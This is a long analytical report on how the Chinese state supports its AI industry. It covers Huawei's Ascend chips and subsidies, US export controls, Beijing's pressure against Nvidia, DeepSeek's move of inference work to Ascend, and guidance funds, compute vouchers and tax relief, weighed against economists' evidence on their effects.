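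The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019), by the National Center for Employee Ownership, an American group that promotes employee ownership, summarised Balding and Clarke's paper as finding that staff hold 99% of the company's economic value but have no control over the company. Control seems to lie with Ren and a small group of senior managers. Huawei is unlisted, so outsiders cannot easily check how much choice employees have in voting for representatives. But Balding and Clarke did not identify a decision that officials had imposed through the union, and the ownership structure alone is weak evidence that officials could impose one.

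### Estimates of state support

Evidence of state support for Huawei is stronger than evidence of state ownership. The most widely cited estimate, published by the Wall Street Journal in December 2019, put that support at up to $75 billion. The newspaper used public records to add up about $46 billion in loans, credit lines and similar support from state lenders, $25 billion in tax savings between 2008 and 2018, $1.6 billion in grants and $2 billion in discounts on land. Huawei replied that its grants were small and that other technology companies could get the same tax breaks.

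More than 60% of the total is credit, which borrowers have to repay, and some of it went to foreign customers to buy Huawei's equipment. The subsidy in a loan is only the difference between its interest rate and the rate a commercial bank would have charged. Still, cheap finance for customers helped Huawei win telecoms contracts, whose profits later paid for chip design. The estimate also covers years before AI chips became important to Huawei's business, so it cannot show how much public money went into Ascend.

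In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the central government and its home city, Shenzhen, to build a network of chip factories. The association had an interest in tighter controls on a competitor and did not publish a calculation that others could check, so the figure is best read as an informed allegation about the project's scale.

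Huawei organises much of the supply chain for its Ascend chips. It designs them, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. Two Chinese memory companies, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have begun to supply the memory. Huawei has also bought stakes in dozens of Chinese suppliers through Hubble, an investment arm it set up in 2019.

Huawei adapts its designs to what these suppliers can make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Huawei had reduced the two processor dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. Huawei probably did this because large dies contain more defects and SMIC's manufacturing process is less mature than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. For one version of the chip, Huawei also chose slower memory that CXMT could already produce in quantity.

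This gives the state a single company through which it can push much of an industry. It has no such company among model developers. Even in chips, though, the state has to balance several firms, because Baidu, Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon also make AI chips and compete with Huawei for the same memory. An instruction to buy domestic chips therefore doesn't always mean buying Huawei's Ascend.

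### American chip controls since 2022

The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019. A year later, it barred chipmakers that use American technology from producing Huawei's designs without a licence, and Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier. In October 2022, Washington extended the controls to the whole country, stopping sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of the machines needed to make comparable ones.

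Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the limits. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Washington blocked the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to replace it. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. HBM supply is now the tightest limit on Ascend production.

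In April 2025 the US government required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for stock it could not sell. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to China, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

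Chinese developers meanwhile found other ways to use American chips, chiefly by renting them in foreign data centres and buying smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote rental supplied about 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggling about 22%. It expected that by the end of the year their total compute would equal that of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

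The November 2026 rule targets remote rental. From 19 November, data centres outside the United States need a licence to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to 정 (2026), in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The rule covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies but exempts some recommendation systems for shopping and social media. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, Washington also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

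Companies felt the effects within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "it sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

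US export controls gave Beijing two reasons to favour Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington can cut off the supply of Nvidia chips at short notice. It can also restore that supply just when Chinese chipmakers need customers, and developers with a choice will usually take Nvidia's chips. The second reason helps to explain why Beijing took several of its strongest steps against Nvidia while the United States was relaxing its controls.

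### How Beijing turned against Nvidia

Chinese officials moved from advice to something close to a ban in about two years.

- In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that regulators had advised companies not to buy the H20. The advice was informal and companies could still ignore it.
- On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors".
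- In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that authorities had urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
- In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China.
- In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.
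- In November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Most of these steps are known only from unnamed sources. The summons was public, but the authorities did not publish the rule on state-funded data centres, so the exact terms are uncertain and officials may have made exceptions. The overall direction is much less doubtful, because several news organisations reported it independently over two years. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, also said in November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping its powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

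The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong give a rough measure of the computing power that Chinese developers lose to Beijing's policy. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, so these chips represent about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 13% of the compute the Institute for Progress expected Chinese AI companies to have at the end of 2026, and Chinese technology firms wanted to buy the chips. American policy is the main reason Chinese developers lack Nvidia's newest chips, but Chinese policy is the reason they cannot import H200s that Washington has approved.

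### DeepSeek's failed training run and its return to Ascend

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a developer under pressure to change chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after the success of R1, Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the two companies still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model to answer users).

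The problems delayed R2, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May 2025. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and gave slow data labelling as another reason for the delay, so the chips may have caused only part of it. Even so, an official suggestion had led one of China's most admired AI companies to lose months of work while foreign competitors were releasing new models.

DeepSeek kept working with Huawei's Ascend chips. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, analysed a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. Cunningham estimated that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's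 current user traffic. He found no proof that DeepSeek had used Ascend for V4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words.

In October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses in daily operation on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

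DeepSeek also published performance figures, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026). With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek put the income from each chip at 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

These are good figures for a commercial service, but they depend heavily on software. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives a cache hit rate of 97.2%, which means DeepSeek had already processed and stored almost all of the input, often because a user was continuing a long conversation. If the rate counts tokens, the chips processed fewer than 3,000 new tokens in an average prompt. DeepSeek has also not published some parts of the system, including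 those that distribute the cache and balance traffic across machines. Another company that installs the published code should not expect the same results immediately.

### Why training is harder to move

Training a large model is one long calculation shared by thousands of chips. Each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and then the chips exchange results before the next step. One slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. A software error may force the developer to go back to an earlier saved version and lose days of work.

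Inference divides into separate requests. A few hundred chips can hold a complete copy of a large model, and if they fail, the operator can send users to another copy. The parameters no longer change, so engineers can spend months adjusting the code for one model on one type of chip. Much of the work is moving parameters through memory, where Huawei is less far behind than in arithmetic. Training after pre-training is partly similar because the model spends much of that time producing trial answers, so developers can move some of this work to Huawei's Ascend chips too.

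Cunningham compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, with Nvidia's GB300. The Nvidia chip has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth, and it is worth three to five Huawei chips for inference and eight to ten for training the most advanced models.

Software accounts for part of this gap. For years developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and had to adapt them to run well on other chips. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is much less mature. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training wherever they could get them.

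Training on Chinese chips is nevertheless possible. The delivery firm Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham found this account technically plausible. He thinks the chips were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, and that the final run could have taken about 33 days. But the model performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

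A larger run would also be possible, but slow. According to Cunningham, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five. Slower chips also delay more than the final run, which may use only a fifth of a project's total compute. Developers run many experiments beforehand, and with slower chips they can test fewer ideas in the same time.

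### Ascend output and the shortage of memory

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is weaker. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The speeds are theoretical maximums in a four-bit number format that AI developers use for inference. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
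| Combined compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of a leading chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second (950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (950DT, assumed) | $40,000 (B300) |

Huawei's output thus amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and only 6% even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth for the money, which is another reason inference suits Ascend. Huawei's shipments have also grown quickly, from 507,000 chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

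Many of these chips have contained more foreign parts than the policy implies. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 export controls took effect, and they later smuggled in more. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

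Huawei still depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the 1.5 million chips estimated for 2026, about 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory, which Huawei can buy in China. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

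CXMT is expanding rapidly, so memory should become less of a constraint towards the end of the decade, and chip performance will then matter more. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, and it fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting large numbers of chips. Its current system links 384, and it planned to ship one with up to 8,192 in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Larger systems can make up for weak chips in some tasks, but they need more power and more careful programming. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030.

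### The data centre at Horinger

The same limits are visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

Huawei does not publish the site's capacity, so researchers estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat these could remove, which indicated how much electricity the computers could use. They then compared the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range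 of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

This comparison of single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, since Chinese companies spread their compute over many places and have been renting more abroad. It is a better measure of what Huawei can do with its own chips when land and electricity are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the operating buildings and equipment cost $6.4 billion and projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's present computing power.

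### A cost now or independence later?

Critics of the policy can point to immediate losses. DeepSeek lost months on a failed training run, and Chinese companies could not import chips that they wanted and Washington had approved. Domestic supply cannot yet make up the shortfall, because SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. The same analyst expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent compute from larger rivals that own data centres.

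The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculated that importing three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank was arguing that Washington should not sell the chips, but its estimate equally supports the argument that Beijing hurts its own developers when it refuses them.

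Supporters of self-reliance reply that the November 2026 rule has proved them right. A company that had planned around rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia saw that month how quickly Washington could cut off access to them. Developers who had already adapted their software to Ascend were better prepared. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to domestic chips could also free the best imported ones for training. DeepSeek seems to do roughly this.

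Pressing developers to use Huawei's chips also has a longer-term benefit. Nvidia improved its software over many years partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it. If DeepSeek and others run real services on Ascend, Huawei will get the same kind of feedback, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve its chips faster than their specifications suggest. Companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would have had little reason to help find faults in Huawei's software.

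That argument justifies some of Beijing's measures better than others. Requiring state-funded data centres to use domestic chips creates users for Huawei's software, and the penalty for inference is moderate. Keeping out H200s helps Huawei less in the short run, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, and an import ban does not help CXMT produce more memory or SMIC get better machines. Guaranteed demand may persuade investors to pay for new factories, but these will take years to increase supply, and developers need the compute now.

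Successful domestic chips would help China whether US export controls are loose or strict, but much more if they are strict. Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under different policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold if China's chip production grows slowly and threefold if it grows fast. If Washington enforces strict controls, the lead would be 17-fold with slow growth and fivefold with fast growth.

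Beijing's policy guards against American controls, but it denies Chinese developers compute they could use today. That tradeoff looks reasonable for inference, where DeepSeek has shown that Huawei's Ascend chips work, but poor for training. Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia this decade, and developers could immediately use the Nvidia H200s that Beijing is holding back.

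## How much does the state pay for, and does the money help?

The Chinese state spends heavily on AI, but most of the money that outsiders can trace goes to chips, data centres and a wide range of start-ups. The companies behind the leading models have relied mainly on private capital, and American companies and investors spend far more on AI than the Chinese state does. State money appears to help most with projects that are too slow or too expensive for private investors, such as chip factories. Economists studying Chinese subsidies in general have found little sign that the money makes the typical recipient more productive.

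### Guidance funds and state shareholders

A guidance fund is a government-backed investment fund meant to draw private capital into favoured industries. The government supplies the initial money and sets the priorities, while professional managers choose which companies to invest in. China had fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024, according to DiPippo and colleagues.

State funds became more important to start-ups because other investors left. Wang traces this change in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk and based partly on interviews with Chinese investors. Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned investors were supplying 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds. A start-up raising yuan could hardly avoid state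 money by then, so having a state fund as a shareholder is weak evidence that officials singled it out.

The table separates what the main funds have announced from what outsiders know of their investments.

| Fund | Announced | Invested |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, in every industry | Over 13 trillion yuan by 2025 | About half |
| National chip fund (the "Big Fund") | 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 200 billion in 2019, 344 billion in 2024 | Stakes in chipmakers such as SMIC; the first phase reported a 125% return by 2019 |
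| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan in January 2025 | Unknown; an official mentioned projects without names or amounts |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan in late 2025 | More than 25 deals, in AI and other fields |

The figures come from DiPippo and colleagues and from Wang. Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, told a press conference on 19 October 2026 that the AI fund had backed a batch of good projects, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

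Even the first row is uncertain. Wang puts the total at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, based on the funds' registered capital. The larger total is probably closer to what the funds hoped to raise. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds, which found that by 2021 only 26% had reached their intended size and only about a third had made any investment.

State investment in DeepSeek also turned out smaller than expected. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, said DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the national AI fund. When a round of about that size closed in June 2026, state investors had supplied 2% of it. Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026).

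State investors were more prominent in the second round, which raised about 100 billion yuan, more than the announced size of the national AI fund. Their share was 27%, or roughly 27 billion yuan. Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026) found in the Hangzhou company registry that a new partnership held 17.3% of DeepSeek's operating company. Its members include the state-owned operator China Mobile, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership, so these investors have a claim on profits but little control.

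According to War on the Rocks, DeepSeek favoured state-backed investors that could provide access to computing infrastructure over those that could offer only capital. A state telecoms company with its own data centres could provide that access, unlike a pension fund.

### Compute vouchers and cheap electricity

A compute voucher is a rebate on the cost of renting chips in a data centre. China's planning commission, the NDRC, encouraged local governments to issue vouchers in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and several provinces now do so. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, vouchers typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost, Shanghai pays up to 80% of some training fees, and Beijing refunds 40% if the developer rents Chinese-made chips and 30% if it rents foreign ones. Beijing's higher rate for Chinese chips also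 steers developers towards suppliers such as Huawei.

Most vouchers are too small to matter much to a leading developer. A standard one is worth between $140,000 and $200,000, and the largest in Hangzhou is worth $1.1 million. DeepSeek estimated the chip rental for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. Even the largest voucher would have covered only a fifth of that run, with nothing left for the experiments before it. But $150,000 of computing could determine whether a ten-person company goes ahead with a project to adapt someone else's open-weight model.

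Hangzhou has set aside 10 billion yuan for its vouchers over four years, or 2.5 billion a year shared among all the city's AI companies. It also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source. Officials rarely pay so directly for a particular kind of release, but the sum is trivial for Alibaba or DeepSeek, which are both based in Hangzhou and published model weights for their own reasons.

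Local governments subsidise electricity as well. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. At those rates, work that costs 100 yuan in electricity on H20s would cost 130 to 150 yuan on Chinese chips at the normal price, and 65 to 75 yuan after a 50% discount.

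The discount therefore more than makes up for the extra electricity, but it doesn't cover the other costs of switching, such as rewriting software. Chips usually cost several times more than the electricity they use over their working lives. Cheap power improves a data centre's margins but is unlikely to explain why a Chinese model is good or cheap.

### Tax relief and government purchasing

Chinese companies as a whole get more from tax breaks than from cash grants. DiPippo and colleagues calculated that non-financial companies listed on China's stock markets received about 308 billion yuan in corporate tax breaks in 2025 and 182 billion in direct subsidies. Neither figure is specific to AI, and both have fallen since 2022 because governments are short of revenue.

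Companies with official high-technology status pay 15% tax on profits instead of 25%. They can also deduct twice what they spend on research. If such a company spends 100 yuan on research, it subtracts 200 yuan from its taxable profit and saves 30 yuan in tax, compared with 15 yuan under an ordinary deduction. By the OECD's measure, Chinese tax incentives were worth more than 32% of research spending to a large, profitable company in 2023, compared with 3% in the United States and an average of 15% in OECD countries.

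However, companies need a profit to use the deduction, and most of those that specialise in language models lose money. They can use it only later, if they survive to make a profit. Tencent and Alibaba benefit straight away because they have profitable businesses in games, advertising and shopping. This form of support therefore favours established companies over the start-ups that compete with them. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, also lists Tencent among the 25 companies that received the most in direct grants in 2024, but does not specify how much of Tencent's grants went to AI.

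Public bodies can support a developer by buying its products. In the first half of 2024, government offices and state-owned enterprises invited bids for hundreds of projects involving large AI models, according to Boullenois and colleagues. The contracts were worth more than 1.3 billion yuan, over twice the total for all of 2023 but only about $180 million for the whole industry. State-owned enterprises could buy far more, since their purchases of all kinds came to about 38 trillion yuan in 2022, compared with 3.5 trillion for government offices.

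Since January 2026, domestic products have had a 20% price advantage in government tenders. Officials assess a Chinese bid of 120 yuan as 96 yuan, so it beats a foreign bid of 100 yuan. The rule matters more for servers and office software than for language models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

### One yuan from Beijing to a start-up

The national venture capital guidance fund works through three layers. Suppose the finance ministry pays one yuan into it.

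1. The national fund passes the yuan to one of three regional funds, such as the one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai. Local governments and other investors add their own money.
2. The regional fund puts the yuan into a smaller fund, which a private venture capital firm usually runs. More investors join.
3. The venture capital firm buys shares in a start-up. Beijing wants the fund's 100 billion yuan to attract a trillion yuan from regional and private investors. If it succeeds, ten more yuan arrive with the original one.
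4. The start-up spends the yuan on engineers, equipment or computing. If it rents Chinese chips in Beijing, a voucher may refund 0.40 yuan.

Each investor adds its own conditions as the money passes through. A local government often requires the company to bring some investment back to its area, perhaps by opening an office there. Wang writes that officials move to new posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results within that time. The venture capital firm also has to repay its own investors.

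More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a buyback clause, according to Wang. If the company misses a target, such as a date for its stock-market listing, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. At an assumed 8% a year, the company would owe 1.47 yuan after five years for each yuan invested. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and funds have pursued founders' own assets and had founders put on a national blacklist of debtors.

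If the company succeeds, the fund sells its shares and the profit goes to the fund's investors, including the state. The state's money is therefore an investment, and the only subsidy is the benefit of getting better terms than a private investor would have offered. With a buyback clause, the terms may be worse than an American start-up would get from an ordinary venture capital firm.

Buyback clauses also undermine the main argument for state investment, that the state can wait longer than private investors. The national fund can hold investments for 15 to 20 years, but the people who deal with the start-up may want their money back in three to five years. Research on a new kind of model may fail for years before it works, and a founder who could lose a home has good reason to choose safer work.

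Beijing has tried to fix this. In January 2025 the State Council told fund managers to tolerate normal losses and stop judging a fund on a single project. A year later four ministries introduced annual reviews of the funds and lists of what they may and may not buy. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the changes are working, and note that earlier reforms with similar aims were carried out unevenly.

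### How the sums compare with American private investment

American private investment in AI is many times larger than the Chinese funds dedicated to AI. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The three phases of China's chip fund add up to nearly $100 billion over more than ten years, less than US private AI investment in 2024 alone. The national AI fund's 60 billion yuan is about $8 billion.

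The Stanford total excludes what the largest American technology companies spend on data centres from their own income. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. China's big companies do the same on a smaller scale. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

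Guidance funds as a whole look more comparable. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. If that share also applied to the roughly 6.5 trillion yuan invested by 2025, those firms would have received around $220 billion. But the estimate covers more than two decades and thousands of companies, including makers of robots and driverless cars, and it combines figures from different datasets.

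There are several other reasons to distrust a simple comparison:

- Chinese totals often count promises, whereas American company accounts record spending.
- A yuan that passes through three funds can appear in the registered capital of each one, so adding up all the funds may count it three times.
- Some announcements are mostly about credit. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry in January 2025, but borrowers have to repay a bank loan.
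- Engineers and construction cost less in China, so a dollar buys more there, except when it buys imported chips.
- The United States has public support too. Wang notes that the third phase of the chip fund is roughly as large as the $52.7 billion that Congress provided for the American chip industry in 2022.

The Chinese state spends more than the United States on industrial policy as a whole. DiPippo and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that support for all industries exceeded 1.7% of China's economic output in 2019, compared with 0.39% in the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the Chinese figure at about 4% for 2023.

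Most of the difference between the two estimates for China comes from their methods. The IMF put a market value on cheap land and credit, and assumed that unlisted companies received support at similar rates to listed ones. That assumption may inflate the total, because other research suggests that listed companies receive an outsized share. Neither estimate separates out support for AI, and much of the money goes to industries such as cars and chemicals.

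### What economists have found

The best evidence that state support helped Chinese AI companies concerns facial recognition. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied companies that sold the technology to Chinese police forces. A company working for the police could often train its software on surveillance video that no private customer could provide.

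Any large contract can help a company through revenue and prestige. To isolate the effect of data, the economists measured how much video each police force could collect, then compared companies working for forces with many cameras to those working for forces with few. They tracked how much new software each company produced before and after the contract. Companies with access to more data later developed substantially more commercial software, including products unrelated to policing.

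This finding probably does not fully apply to language models. Facial-recognition companies needed police video, which was scarce, whereas developers train language models largely on text and code that are available to companies in many countries. Chinese language-model developers are shortest of advanced chips, which a police force cannot supply. Public contracts could still give Chinese developers a data advantage in health care, factory robots or driverless cars, where useful records are harder to obtain.

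*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng, 2024) compares companies funded by government venture funds with companies funded by private ones. The government funds spread their money over more of the country and chose companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than the privately backed ones. Private investors also tended to follow the government funds, especially when a fund had backed a less proven company in its own area.

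The study is evidence against the view that the money is simply wasted. Officials in a smaller city may know a local company that investors in Beijing or Shanghai have overlooked, and by investing they signal to others that it is worth considering. But growth is a poor measure of the quality of a company's software, and the government funds may have chosen companies that would have grown anyway. Frontier developers also have different needs from small local companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot were already well known by the time they needed billions, and another hundred small AI companies would not give China a better top model.

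Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren (2022) reached a more negative conclusion about direct subsidies. In *Picking Winners?* they used listed Chinese companies' annual reports from 2007 to 2018 to compare the subsidies each company received with its productivity, roughly its output relative to its labor and capital. Less productive companies tended to receive more, and they fell further behind afterwards. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth. Some subsidies were associated with higher employment, which suggests that officials were partly protecting jobs.

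The sample ends before the rise of chatbots, when most of today's model developers were not publicly listed or did not exist. It also covers grants, which a company keeps regardless of how it performs, whereas a state fund that holds shares loses money if the company fails. The study still gives reason to doubt that officials can recognise the best companies in advance. An official who has to keep a large employer open will probably make the same choice in AI as in other industries.

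In 2025, the IMF estimated that industrial policy had lowered China's productivity by about 1.2% and its economic output by as much as 2%, according to DiPippo and colleagues. Subsidies encourage some industries to produce too much, drawing in workers and capital that would have been more useful elsewhere. Trade barriers hold back output in others. These losses are in the level of productivity and output, and do not recur each year.

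A government may accept such a loss if it wants domestic chips for security reasons. The IMF's result is compatible with success in a particular field, and it cannot show whether AI funding improved Chinese models. But it shows that the funding has a cost to the rest of the economy, which American accounts of China's advantage often leave out.

### Where state money helps and where it is wasted

The most detailed layer-by-layer assessment is *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND paper by Chan, Smith and colleagues. They judged that Chinese state support for research, training, subsidised computing and new uses of AI would probably speed up the industry's progress. But they credited most of the growth to private technology companies and expected China to remain a close second to the United States. *AI Race* (2025), RAND's summary of the paper, identifies domestic chips, energy supply and shortages of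 skilled people as the areas where the state can help most.

In all three areas, private companies have a reason to invest too little. A chip factory takes years to build and may never match a Taiwanese one. An engineer trained at one company's expense can leave for another. The state has also paid for research laboratories. Chan and colleagues found that the ones local governments set up, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, play an important part in basic research, technical standards and training.

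Data centres have a worse record. Since 2022 the central government has encouraged companies to place them in western provinces with cheap power, and to send work there from coastal cities. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025) lists poorly built data centres among the programme's problems. Wang writes that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the finished sites stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers abandoned more than 100 projects.

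Chan and colleagues also criticised how scarce AI chips were divided among Chinese companies. A provincial government can pay for a building quickly, and it looks good in an official's record. But a large training run needs thousands of good chips in one place, so dividing them among ten half-empty sites makes them much less useful.

The House committees that reported on Chinese models in November 2026 gave more weight to the money. They devoted an annex to state support, and their chairmen wrote that subsidised computing, state funds and state shareholders sustain loss-making developers whose prices American companies struggle to match. All three forms of support exist, but it is unclear whether they are large enough to explain the prices.

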